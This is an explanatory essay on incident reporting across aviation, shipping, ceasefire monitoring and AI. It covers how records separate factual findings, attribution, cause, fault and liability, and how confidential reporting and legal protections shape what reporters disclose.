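# Separating Fact from Blame in Shared Safety Incident Reporting

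## What an incident record can say, from event to liability

Incident reporting is the practice of recording events that caused harm, or nearly did, and sharing the record with people who were not there. Aviation and shipping have done it for decades, ceasefire missions do something similar in war zones, and volunteers and researchers now do it for artificial intelligence. The parties to an incident often disagree about it. An airline and an aircraft manufacturer may agree that a plane left the runway but dispute nearly everything else, so whoever writes the record has to decide how much of the dispute to settle. Many settle as little as they can, establishing what happened and leaving blame to a court or regulator, though often nobody ends up deciding it.

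Each system sets its own threshold for what belongs in the record. In aviation, the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the threshold in *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind its rules for international flight. Under the annex, an event counts as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing. A "serious incident" carries a high probability of an accident, and the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result".

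### Who keeps the records, and for whom

Safety investigators are the most formal recorders of incidents. Governments run safety investigations, whose only stated purpose is to prevent recurrence. The state where an airliner crashes opens the investigation. The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, according to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. ICAO expects a preliminary report within 30 days, which the investigating state may keep confidential, and encourages a public final report within a year. The most important readers are the regulators, airlines and manufacturers that can act on the findings.

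Shipping has a similar arrangement. Since 2010, states have had to investigate every casualty that destroys a ship, kills someone or severely damages the environment, according to *Casualty*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The final reports go into a public database, and IMO committees review them for rules that need changing and lessons to share with seafarers.

Confidential reporting systems depend on people volunteering what they saw or did. The staff who receive the reports know who sent them, but remove identities before sharing anything. The best-known example, the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States, takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA runs it with money from the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the 2023 intake as 106,087 reports.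 Slides on the system (NASA, 2021) list government agencies, airlines, manufacturers, unions, flight schools, researchers and journalists as users of the de-identified reports.

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misjudged a night approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, narrowly missed high ground and discovered the mistake only after landing. They told their employer's new internal reporting programme, and United sent a cautionary notice to its own pilots. Six weeks later, on 1 December, TWA Flight 514 descended too early at the same place and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. There was no channel for passing United's notice to TWA. In *ASRS*, its published case for confidential reporting, NASA traces the idea of a national reporting system to that failure. The case is an especially clear argument for sharing incident records because the useful knowledge was already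 in writing.

Ceasefire monitors also work for governments, but as neutral observers who belong to none of the parties to the dispute. On 21 March 2014, all participating states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and Ukraine, agreed to send a Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine. The first monitors arrived within a day, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (UI, 2021). The mission, now closed, had a mandate to help reduce tensions, and it addressed its daily reports to the media and the general public. Publication fits the mandate because it gave the two armies, foreign governments and newspaper readers the same account of the previous day's shelling.

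Public incident databases have the least power of any of these recorders. Editors of the AI Incident Database, which collects cases where an AI system played a part in harm or near harm, cannot enter a building or demand a log file. They work from published sources such as news articles, court filings and company disclosures. Anyone may submit a source or read the database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the collection as an archive of evidence and warns researchers against treating it as a census of AI harm. The database is useful because it gathers scattered cases, so that someone studying fabricated legal citations, for example, can find them in one place.

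### Five levels of statement

The sentences in an incident record make claims of different kinds, and a reader who accepts one kind has not thereby accepted the next.

- A *factual finding* describes the event: what happened, where and when, with evidence behind it and nothing about why.
- *Attribution* identifies the party or system that did the act.
- A *causal finding* is the claim that the event would probably not have happened, or would have been less likely, without some act or condition.
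- *Fault* is the judgement that a party should have acted otherwise.
- *Liability* is a legal duty to pay, to undergo punishment or to put things right.

Suppose a hospital hires a contractor to remove duplicate entries from its booking system. The contractor gives the job to an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software. A separate company, the developer, built the agent. The contractor is the deployer because it put the agent to use. The next morning, the hospital finds that a large part of its appointments is missing from the system.

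| Level | A sentence at that level | Evidence the sentence would need |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Between 02:10 and 02:14 on 4 March, 11,400 appointment records disappeared from the hospital's booking system. | The database log, and a comparison with the previous night's backup |
| Attribution | The AI agent that the contractor operated sent the delete commands. | The agent's own log, matched in time to the database log, and proof that nobody else was using the same account |
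| Cause | The loss would probably not have happened if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete records. | The account's settings that night, and a rerun on a copy of the system without the permission, to see whether the agent finds another way |
| Fault | The contractor should have tried the task on a copy of the records first. | A standard to judge by (the contract, the developer's instructions, normal practice in the trade) and proof of what the contractor knew |
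| Liability | The contractor must pay the hospital the cost of restoring the records. | The contract and the applicable law, proof of the loss, and a court ruling or a settlement |

The event sentence is the easiest to support, but even it needs careful wording. It uses "disappeared" because "deleted" would presuppose that someone or something did the deleting. Attribution can be hard because a database log identifies only an account, and a person with the right password could have typed the same commands.

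An incident can have several causes, even when it is attributed to a single actor. The hospital's IT staff may have granted the delete permission, the contractor may never have told the agent what counts as a duplicate, and the developer may have shipped an agent that does not stop to ask. All three can be true, and each party will probably prefer a report that focuses on the other two. ICAO's vocabulary allows for this. It includes both the "causes" that led to an accident and "contributing factors", whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. Both definitions end by stating that identifying causes or contributing factors does not imply fault or any administrative, civil or criminal liability.

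Judging fault requires a standard of conduct, which no log contains. If hardly any contractor in the trade rehearses a clean-up on copied data, the contractor in the example may have caused the loss without being at fault by the trade's own standard. Someone could reasonably argue that the whole trade is careless, but that argument no longer rests on the evidence about 4 March. Liability can also differ from fault. A contract may cap what a careless contractor owes, and some laws make a party pay for harm even if it was not careless.

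### Where each recorder stops

The classic statement of the separation between fact and blame is paragraph 3.1 of Annex 13. ICAO wrote there that the "sole objective" of an investigation "shall be the prevention of accidents and incidents", and added, "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." ICAO adopted the first edition of the Annex in 1951 but added this principle later. The Annex's table of amendments lists the objective of an investigation among the changes of December 1975. Later amendments added rules that keep investigators apart from courts and prosecutors.

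Paragraph 3.1 rules out the top two levels but allows the lower three, so accident investigators tend to report in great detail who did what and why. They generally identify people by role, as in "the first officer", since ICAO added a provision in 2010 against disclosing the names of those involved. In the hospital case, an investigator following this model would write the first three sentences in the table but not the rest. The investigator might add a safety recommendation, perhaps that agents should start work without permission to delete anything. Under ICAO's definition, a recommendation must never have the purpose of creating a presumption of blame or liability.

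Confidential reporting systems often publish an event and its cause, at least as the reporter understood them, but remove the actor's identity. NASA argues that the great strength of voluntary reports is that they can answer "the question of why", because analysts can ask the person who made the mistake. If the contractor's engineer filed such a report, other hospitals would learn that an agent with delete permission and a vague instruction had emptied a booking system, but not whose agent it was or which hospital was affected.

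Many ceasefire monitors report violations without even attributing them to a side. The summary at the head of the OSCE's *Daily report* (2017) for 13 September recorded more ceasefire violations in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions than in the previous reporting period, without identifying which side had fired. It also listed places where monitors could not move freely. The head of the mission, Yaşar Halit Çevik, later told the OSCE's Permanent Council that it could help the sides to coordinate but "cannot become an adjudicator", according to Ukrinform's *Chief Monitor*. A monitor who followed this practice at the hospital would write the first sentence in the table and perhaps add that the contractor had refused to hand over the agent's log.

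The AI Incident Database does not fit on the same scale, because its editors repeat claims that they do not themselves vouch for. They fill in fields for the *alleged* developer, the *alleged* deployer and the *alleged* harmed parties. Before admitting a case, they do make one rough causal judgement about whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. But Atherton and McGregor tell researchers that an incident title is "not a finding of legal liability or technical causation". If a court formally finds a violation, however, the guide instructs editors to state the finding directly. A single entry on the hospital could thus hold a newspaper's attribution, the contractor's denial and eventually a judge's ruling on damages, none of which the editors decided. Readers of any incident record therefore need to check both the level of a statement and who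 vouches for it.

### The case for separation and the case against

The oldest argument for keeping blame out of incident reports is that people will otherwise keep quiet. The FAA concluded that pilots would not trust a reporting programme run by the body that could punish them, so it asked NASA to act as an "honest broker". NASA claims more broadly that people are generally willing to share what they know if they can expect confidentiality and protection from disciplinary and legal consequences.

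A related claim is that the airline, the manufacturer and their governments, which hold most of the evidence about a crash, will hand it over more readily to an inquiry that cannot find against them. In describing marine investigations, the IMO both encourages full cooperation between states and disclaims any attempt to apportion blame or determine liability.

For ceasefire monitors, the argument against assigning blame is that they need the armed men they might accuse to let them through checkpoints every day. It is less clear how much access this restraint gains them. In the same address to the Permanent Council, Ukrinform reported, Çevik complained of persistent restrictions on movement, mostly in areas outside government control, and of gunfire aimed at the mission's drones.

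The people harmed by the event usually want to know who did it and whether anyone will be held accountable. If the record stops at cause or earlier, they have to find out elsewhere. Sometimes they do not even receive the safety findings. ICAO acknowledged in March 2026 that states had terminated some investigations or transferred them to other organisations, so that final reports came late or never. In response, it adopted an amendment that applies from November 2028, accompanied by guidance on communicating with victims and their families.

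Critics also object that silence about fault protects repeat offenders. Euromaidan Press' *If someone hates OSCE monitors more than Ukrainians do* (2015) describes how Ukrainian soldiers, foreign journalists and internet users accused the OSCE mission of ignoring violations by Russian forces, and how a meme about "blind observers" spread. The mission replied to later criticism by saying that its mandate was to monitor, report and facilitate dialogue, and that the sides were responsible for ending the shelling, according to Interfax's *OSCE SMM rejects blame that it hasn't taken measures* (2016). That reply answers the charge that the mission failed to stop the war, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know which side keeps breaking the ceasefire, since a count of explosions by region doesn't show who was responsible.

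These arguments apply to different levels, so a recorder can accept one without accepting the others. Protecting the pilot who reports a mistake requires hiding the pilot's name, and perhaps the airline's, but it does not justify vagueness about causes. The access argument supports withholding attribution, but it is weaker wherever the recorder can get the evidence without the parties' permission. In the hospital case, whether the recorder needs permission would depend on who holds the agent's log.

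## Confidential reports and protection from punishment

Some evidence exists only in people's memories, so a court can't obtain it by ordering a company to hand over its logs. In the hospital case, the engineer who instructed the agent may be the only person who knows that there was time for a rehearsal but nobody held one, and the engineer has good reason to keep quiet about it. Confidential reporting systems try to collect such evidence by promising reporters confidentiality and some protection from punishment.

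NASA's *Routine Summer Operations* (2026), an issue of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) newsletter, reprints a typical account. On a hot morning in New Orleans, the pilot of a single-engine plane accepted a takeoff on a 3,697-foot runway with a slight tailwind. The plane accelerated slowly, and the pilot braked too late to stop on the runway. It came to rest in the grass about 30 feet past the end. The pilot listed three mistakes: accepting the short runway, not checking how much the heat had thinned the air, and waiting too long to abort the takeoff. The plane was undamaged and later took off from a longer runway. Without the report, the public would probably have no record of the pilot's reasoning.

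### The path of a report

The FAA launched the reporting programme on 30 April 1975, and by 15 August it had signed an agreement for NASA to receive and analyse the reports instead. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current terms, the FAA will not ask NASA for a report or for any information that might reveal who was involved, and NASA will not supply either. The FAA also states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA still pays for the system, so NASA is independent in the sense that it holds the names of the people involved.

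A reporter fills in a form online or on paper. An identity strip at the top contains the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA, two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days.

The screening determines whether the promise of confidentiality applies. NASA sends reports of criminal offences to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. It leaves the reporter's name on both kinds of report. A pilot who describes an accident to NASA has therefore given the regulator an account with their name on it, and NASA warns people not to submit such reports.

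For everyone else, an analyst may use the phone number on the strip to call the reporter and clear up a point. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. After that, NASA has no name to give a court and no way to reach the reporter if somebody later disputes the account. Analysts also delete whatever might identify the reporter or other people in the account. They can leave the location in. The July 2026 newsletter names the New Orleans airport, presumably because the short runway was part of the lesson, but uses "ZZZ" for an airport in another story.

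NASA sorts every report into a broad category, but only those analysts select for full analysis enter the public database. Analysts combine multiple reports of the same event into a single record, check the coding and destroy the originals.

NASA can send an alert much sooner if a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure. It removes identifying details and writes to whoever can fix the problem, using an Alert Bulletin for urgent matters and a For Your Information notice for lesser ones. NASA cannot order a repair. In 2023 it sent a notice about taxiway markings to Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the area met standards, but that it would enlarge the painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. The airport agreed to fix the hazard without admitting fault, which is much easier to do when nobody has made an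 accusation.

In May 2026 NASA received 10,105 reports and issued 38 alerts, about one for every 266 reports. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,964 reports, flight attendants 1,677 and controllers 268. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, and AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total since 1976 at over 2.3 million reports and more than 8,150 alerts.

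### What the reporter gets in return

The stronger of two protections for people who file reports in the United States is a regulation, 14 CFR 91.25. It bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except in cases of accidents or criminal offences.

That regulation does not help a pilot whose mistake the FAA discovers by another route, for example from a controller. For this case the FAA's circular adds a waiver of penalties. The FAA can still investigate and formally find a violation, but it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

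1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 (the FAA's power to re-examine certificate holders) that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
3. No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the five years before the event.
4. The person proves that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

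The stamped strip proves that the pilot met the fourth condition. If the FAA had decided that the New Orleans takeoff broke a rule, a pilot with a clean record and a strip dated in time could expect to keep flying, but with a finding of violation on file. Under the third condition, that finding would make the pilot ineligible for the waiver for any further violation in the next five years. The circular contains no promise about revoking a certificate, and the FAA notes at the top that its contents lack the force of law, so the waiver is a policy and less secure than the regulation beside it.

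The terms also give people a reason to file that has little to do with candour. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake can file a report, with little effort, as protection in case of punishment. NASA ends its anniversary newsletter with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!"

The accident exclusion is harder to defend, because it depends on luck. If the plane in New Orleans had hit something solid beyond the runway and suffered major damage, the promise would not have covered the same three mistakes. The usual defence is that accident investigators need the names and have their own powers to obtain the facts.

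US airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which staff report through their employer. A committee of the FAA, the employer and the union votes on each report, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The FAA will generally take no action if all three accept the report, but the reporter could face enforcement if they reject it. The reporter therefore has to trust a committee that includes the regulator, whereas the conditions of the NASA system are known in advance.

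### CHIRP, and the line at gross negligence

The United Kingdom's counterpart is CHIRP, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme, which has taken aviation reports since 1982 and maritime reports since 2003. The independent charity that runs it cannot waive penalties, so it offers reporters confidentiality instead. CHIRP also follows up individual cases more than NASA does. If the reporter agrees, its staff raise the concern with the company or regulator without naming the reporter, ask for a response and publish the lesson in a newsletter. Staff need to be able to contact the reporter to do this, so they do not normally act on anonymous reports. They delete the reporter's personal details when the case closes.

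Confidentiality matters even more at sea. A ship may have an owner in Greece, a Panamanian flag and a crew hired through an agency in Manila. The crew's greatest fear is often that the agency will not offer them another contract, and no regulator can protect them from that. With only twenty people aboard, a detailed report can reveal who wrote it even without a name, so CHIRP generally has to withhold the ship's identity as well.

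European Union law protects reporters by limiting how those who know their names can punish them. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires aviation staff to report listed occurrences within 72 hours. Most reports go first to the employer, which passes the information to the national authority. An employer with the power to dismiss the reporter may therefore know who made the mistake. The regulation forbids employers to penalise staff because of a report. It also bars governments from starting proceedings over inadvertent infringements that they learned of only through mandatory or voluntary reporting, though national criminal law takes precedence.

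These rules follow the principle of just culture, which protects people from punishment for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. The regulation defines an honest mistake as one that could be expected of someone with the same experience and training. People lose protection for wilful misconduct. They also lose it if they show a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk, together with a profound failure of professional care, and thereby cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise safety. A bad outcome alone does not remove the protection, because the test is the person's conduct.

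Somebody has to apply that test, so a just-culture system cannot avoid judging fault. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), written by a working group of regulators, airlines and unions, describes one method, which is to ask the reporter's peers whether they could be sure of not making the same error in the same circumstances. If they answer "probably not", blame is inappropriate. In his foreword, the psychologist James Reason reported that aviation organisations using such methods judged only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events culpable, and he acknowledged a grey area requiring case-by-case decisions. Those odds are encouraging, but a controller deciding whether to report an event still has to guess how others will judge it.

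### Does less punishment bring more reports?

Denmark's experience is the standard evidence that protecting people from punishment leads them to report more. Fear of sanctions had kept Danish air traffic controllers from reporting losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. The head of their association described the problem on prime-time television in 2000, and a parliamentary committee took it up. Under the law that followed, reporters gained immunity if they filed within 72 hours and the event involved no accident, sabotage or substance abuse, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). Gross negligence also removed the immunity. Employers could still retrain controllers or take them off duty, as long as the purpose was not to punish them.

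Reports from Danish air traffic control rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the first year after it, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. Reports of losses of separation, the only category present both before and after, rose about threefold, from the same 15 to between 40 and 50. This suggests that controllers had previously reported little else, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

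According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference, the law took effect in August 2001. The paper lists 3,617 reports for 2002 across all of Danish aviation, about 24 per cent of them from air traffic control. Reports of operational occurrences, which pilots had already been filing under the old rules, rose by more than 75 per cent, far less than the sixty-five-fold rise in the controllers' total.

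Even the smaller increases cannot be credited to immunity alone. The same law made reporting compulsory, with a fine for failing to report, and made it an offence to disclose a report. The regulator issued lists of reportable events, including equipment failures that incriminate nobody. Naviair, the air traffic control provider, briefed its controllers at length and set up a department with six investigators who told people what became of their reports. Any of these changes could have raised the count, and there was no comparison group without immunity. Controllers also had a self-interested reason to report, because if a pilot reported a situation that a controller had caused, the controller was protected from punishment only after reporting it too.

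The other classic study, Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), compared eight units in two hospitals over about six months. Researchers on a larger project counted medication errors from patient charts and what staff told them. Edmondson surveyed the staff about teamwork and leadership, while an observer who did not know the error counts visited the units and interviewed people. The number of detected errors differed about tenfold between the lowest unit and the highest. Units with better-rated nurse managers tended to have more detected errors, although Edmondson had expected good teams to make fewer. She attributed this to staff in the open units being willing to talk about mistakes that others hid.

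The observer's impressions supported her, but the study covered only eight units, and managers were not randomly assigned. Patients in some units may have been sicker and received more drugs, which creates more chances for error. The true number of errors was unknown, so a high count could partly reflect worse care. The study also concerned fear of a manager, and no legal penalty changed during it, so it supports the mechanism behind immunity laws but does not test such a law.

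Later figures have the same difficulty. Skeyes, Belgium's air traffic control provider, received 2,029 reports in 2025, twenty times as many as 15 years earlier, and its *More reporting, reflecting a safety culture well anchored* credits the company's own safety culture. Swissinfo's *Significantly more civil aviation incidents logged in Switzerland* attributes a Swiss increase to at least two main causes, better reporting and the recovery of air traffic after the pandemic. NASA's own intake fell from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 and had almost recovered by 2023. Pilots were flying less in 2020, which is a more likely reason for the drop than greater fear of the FAA.

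Some evidence also suggests that reporting falls when people lack protection. PSQH, a patient-safety magazine, cites 2003 work by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker on confidential systems whose contributors faced exposure through court proceedings. Reports to those systems fell dramatically or almost stopped. *Procedural justice for all*, a study of European aviation, describes a long-standing view among scholars that criminal proceedings are a major deterrent to reporting. Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that fear suppresses reports. It does not show how many more reports a given promise of immunity would produce, and none of these studies separates the effect of immunity from the effects of the duties, training and feedback that usually come with it.

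### Why the reports give no rates and settle no disputes

The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. The Global Aviation Information Network calls more reporting a healthy sign and warns that a lack of reports does not mean an operation is safe. That may be right, but reports can rise either because more incidents happened or because people were more willing to report them. When reports to a safety programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) fell in 2025, the foundation said better compliance and training might be the reasons, according to AIN, but cautioned that employees might be taking part less.

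The underlying problem is self-selection. NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, but cannot tell whether that is more than half of all such deviations or a small fraction. Near collisions may seem to cluster in one area because pilots there know the reporting system better. No calculation on the reports alone can correct for this, because they don't show how many people did not report.

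NASA tells readers that it "does not verify or validate reports", so the individual accounts are unverified too. In the July 2026 newsletter, an airline crew describes landing at Denver in rain so heavy that they could barely see past the nose. The captain recalls that the tower urgently told them to clear the runway and that, under that pressure, they turned towards a closed taxiway. The first officer complains that the tower had not updated them on the weather. The two accounts support each other, but both come from the same cockpit, and the newsletter has no reply from the controller. Readers can learn how pressure from a tower feels during a bad landing, but they can't tell whether the controller did anything wrong.

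Confidential reports are most useful when somebody else can check the claim without the reporter's help. In 2023 NASA passed on a report that two official charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting. An FAA office compared the charts, confirmed the discrepancy and arranged a correction. It did not need to know who had noticed the discrepancy or whether that person had also flown the pattern badly.

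### Protecting a pilot and protecting a company

The pilot's waiver covers a penalty owed to the state, and the state can choose to forgo it. A liable party usually owes compensation to someone who has suffered a loss. If a government shields an airline from a passenger's claim in exchange for a frank report, it benefits the airline by denying the passenger compensation.

Pilots and companies also have different incentives. A pilot who cuts corners is on the plane, so he already has a strong reason to avoid a crash. A company can save money by skipping training or testing while others bear the risk, and the prospect of paying damages is one deterrent. A company is also less likely to be the only source of the facts, because its conduct leaves contracts and purchase records, and other employees can testify.

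Regulators do make bargains with firms. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) gives companies a procedure for reporting their own apparent violations. DOT, the US transport department, describes a separate rule for airlines that record and analyse routine flight data in an approved programme. The FAA promises not to use that data in enforcement against the airlines or their employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. This protects them only from the regulator and does not address compensation.

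Companies reply that the threat of lawsuits discourages them from reporting, just as the threat of suspension discourages pilots, and that their lawyers will advise staff to write nothing down. This objection is serious, and it is the reason for the rules that keep investigation records out of court, but it justifies protecting only the report. Even when a pilot reports confidentially, the FAA can still act on evidence from other sources. In the hospital case, a confidential system could protect the engineer who admits to skipping the rehearsal and keep that admission out of any claim, while the hospital could still sue the contractor using its own database log and the contract. Proposals for confidential AI reporting need the same separation between the report and other evidence, because the company that employs the witness will often be the likely defendant.

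## Keeping safety investigations apart from courts and prosecutors

NASA can protect a reporter by returning the identity strip, but an accident investigator has to keep the file. After a fatal crash, it may contain the cockpit recording, interviews with the surviving crew and drafts in which analysts test possible explanations. Prosecutors and bereaved families have good reasons to want all of it. Lawmakers have therefore separated safety investigations from court proceedings by setting up an independent investigative body, leaving blame to a separate inquiry, restricting access to the most sensitive records and limiting what a court can do with the published report.

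### Two inquiries into one accident

ICAO requires each state to have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of any other body that could interfere. The regulator has an obvious reason to interfere, since it licensed the pilots and approved the airline's procedures. ICAO added this standard to Annex 13 only in 2016.

The investigation must also be separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings to apportion blame or liability, though the annex does not discourage such proceedings. ICAO expects the two inquiries to coordinate at the crash site, because police or magistrates may be there with their own experts and both teams will want the same objects. Its notes suggest that a judicial official carry the flight recorders to the laboratory, so that the court keeps custody and the safety investigators get the data without waiting for a trial. An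 official can also attend any test that would alter a piece of wreckage. The two inquiries can then share physical evidence while keeping their interviews separate.

The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that ICAO's standards bind states, whereas its recommended practices are advisory. Annex 13 contains both. A state can depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable, but it must notify ICAO of the difference, as the Council of the European Union noted in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/714* (2026). Annex 13's standards require states to keep safety investigations separate from judicial proceedings and to give investigators access to all the evidence without delay. But ICAO only recommends that states get their investigators and judicial authorities to cooperate, and investigators would need that cooperation to exercise their right of access when a prosecutor has locked up the wreckage.

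The maritime equivalent is the Casualty Investigation Code, which the IMO adopted in 2008. It took effect in January 2010, according to *Conventions and Resolutions*, a page from MAIIF, the marine investigators' international forum. Under the Code, a safety investigation should be separate from and independent of any other investigation, though states may still run civil, criminal and administrative ones alongside it. This wording is firmer than in the preceding 1997 code, where the IMO wrote only that a casualty investigation should "ideally" be separate.

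MAIIF also points out that the main treaty on safety at sea makes Parts I and II of the Code mandatory and leaves Part III as guidance. Part II requires states to let investigators report without direction from anyone the outcome may affect. The detailed advice on keeping records confidential is in Part III, so a state can ignore it without breaking the treaty, whereas the equivalent protection in aviation is a standard.

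Part II gives seafarers some protection of their own. According to the seafarers' union federation ITF, investigators must tell them the nature and basis of the inquiry and allow them access to legal advice. The advice should cover the risk of incriminating themselves, their right to stay silent and any protection against later use of their evidence. The explanation matters because a sailor held in a foreign port may not be able to tell a safety investigator from a police officer. However, a sailor who stays silent on a lawyer's advice gives the safety inquiry no evidence.

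The Code sets no deadline for a report. In *Casualty Investigations* (2026), the marine insurers' association IUMI cites figures from dry cargo shipowners on the bulk carriers lost between 2013 and 2022. Reports were available for 19 of the losses (73 per cent) and took about 28 months on average. In the IMO's *Proposal for a review of the Casualty Investigation Code* (2024), a group of states and industry bodies asked for changes to the Code, mainly to improve the quality and timeliness of reports. The IMO has agreed to a review and aims to finish it in 2028. Delay weakens the separation in practice, because if the trial comes first, the public hears who was to blame before it learns how to prevent another accident.

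### Cockpit recordings, witness statements and the balancing test

Paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 lists the records that a state must not release for purposes other than investigation unless a special test permits it:

- cockpit voice and image recordings, and transcripts of them
- statements that investigators took from witnesses
- communications between people who were operating the aircraft
- medical or private information about those involved
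- air traffic control recordings and transcripts
- the investigators' analysis and opinions, and the draft final report

Cockpit recordings are protected from the moment of the accident, and they stay protected after the final report is published. Everything else on the list is protected only once investigators have it. ICAO also tells states to refer requests for a record to its original source where possible, and recommends that investigators keep only copies. An airline therefore can't hide its maintenance log from a court by giving it to the investigators.

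The test has two stages when someone wants a record for legal or disciplinary proceedings. A "competent authority", which may be a court, must first be satisfied that the proceedings cannot settle a significant disputed fact without the record. It then weighs the value of disclosure against the likely harm to this investigation and to future ones, at home and abroad. ICAO's list of considerations includes the requester's intended use, the consent of the people concerned and whether identities can be removed. It also includes any reasonable indication in the record of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent, a threshold close to the one used for reporters under just culture. The authority may have to decide separately whether someone can see the record and whether they can use it.

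ICAO assigns no weights to these considerations, and two honest judges could easily reach opposite results. A state can avoid this case-by-case uncertainty by applying the test once to a whole category of records and writing the answer into law. In some countries, officials must also reconcile the protection of safety records with freedom-of-information laws that give the public broad access to official documents, according to an information paper for a 2026 ICAO regional meeting.

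Whether a court releases a safety investigation's records to the police can depend on the type of record, as an English case shows. A vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in August 2015, killing eleven people. Sussex Police, who were considering charges against the pilot, asked the High Court for film from cameras in the cockpit, the pilot's statements to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) and material from the investigators' tests. In 2016 the court released the film and refused the rest. The film was a direct record of the flight, and no aviation rule had required anyone to make it. The statements were given to safety investigators, who can compel a witness to answer. If investigators passed those answers to the police, a suspect would lose the right to silence, and pilots in later investigations would be more guarded.

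The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Transportation Safety Board v Carroll-Byrne* (2022), which concerned the cockpit voice recording itself. An Air Canada plane came down short of the runway at Halifax during a snowstorm in March 2015. Everyone survived, but injured passengers brought a class action against the airline, its pilots, Airbus, the airport authority and others. The airport authority asked for the recording to defend itself. Canadian law makes such recordings privileged, but a court can order disclosure if the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege.

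The judge in Nova Scotia listened to the recording in private. He found that it bore directly on the cause of the accident and filled gaps in the pilots' memories that no other evidence could fill, so he ordered its release to the parties under confidentiality terms. A majority of the Supreme Court upheld the order. The majority held that a judge should consider how relevant the recording is, how much it would prove and whether the parties can get the same information elsewhere, and weigh this against the pilots' privacy and the effect on safety. The Transportation Safety Board had also wanted to argue its case to the judge without the other parties present. The majority found that the Board had no right to do so, since the parties could hardly answer arguments they had not heard.

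Investigators fear that pilots will say less if they expect lawyers to hear them. Canadian judges have been sceptical that this happens in the cockpit. In an earlier dispute over an Air France crash in Toronto, the Ontario judge George Strathy doubted that any professional pilot would risk his own life by holding back critical communications because a court might later hear them. His reasoning seems right for a crew in the middle of a bad landing, but it is much less convincing for an interview a week later, when silence is no longer dangerous and may be the best legal strategy. The Shoreham court's distinction between the film and the pilot's statements makes sense for the same reason.

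### The published report in a courtroom

The final report is meant to be read, so secrecy cannot protect it. ICAO therefore exempts the report from paragraph 5.12, but maintains that using its analysis, conclusions or safety recommendations to assign blame in court goes against the purpose of the investigation. ICAO suggests three remedies, though it only recommends that states consider them. A state can hold a separate investigation for other purposes, allow courts to use the facts in the report but not the analysis, or exclude the whole report as evidence of blame.

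English law had done none of this for air accidents when the Court of Appeal decided *Rogers v Hoyle* in 2014. Orlando Rogers had died in May 2011 when the Tiger Moth in which he was a passenger, a biplane designed in the 1930s, crashed in Dorset. His family sued the pilot, Scott Hoyle, for negligence and relied on the AAIB's published report. Hoyle asked the court to exclude it. An old precedent supported him. It required a civil court to ignore an earlier court's findings, because the trial judge has to reach an independent view of the evidence. The transport secretary and IATA, the airlines' trade association, joined the case out of concern for future investigations.

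The Court of Appeal let the family use the report. It held that the precedent covers findings by people who, like an earlier judge, only weighed the evidence. AAIB inspectors are experts who have examined the wreckage themselves, and English civil courts routinely hear expert opinion and second-hand accounts of fact. The trial judge could decide how much weight each part of the report deserved, and Hoyle could bring his own experts to contradict it. The court also held that although the AAIB does not investigate in order to apportion blame, others may use its published work for that purpose. Litigants had used such reports before, and the court had no evidence that this had deterred witnesses from cooperating.

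The legal part of this reasoning is stronger than its prediction about witnesses. Evidence of witnesses who kept quiet is hard to find, for the same reason that NASA cannot count the pilots who never filed a report. The harm from excluding the report was more concrete. A family suing over a small plane crash may be unable to pay for a second investigation, and the wreckage may be gone or no longer useful. Excluding the report would have helped whichever side could afford more experts.

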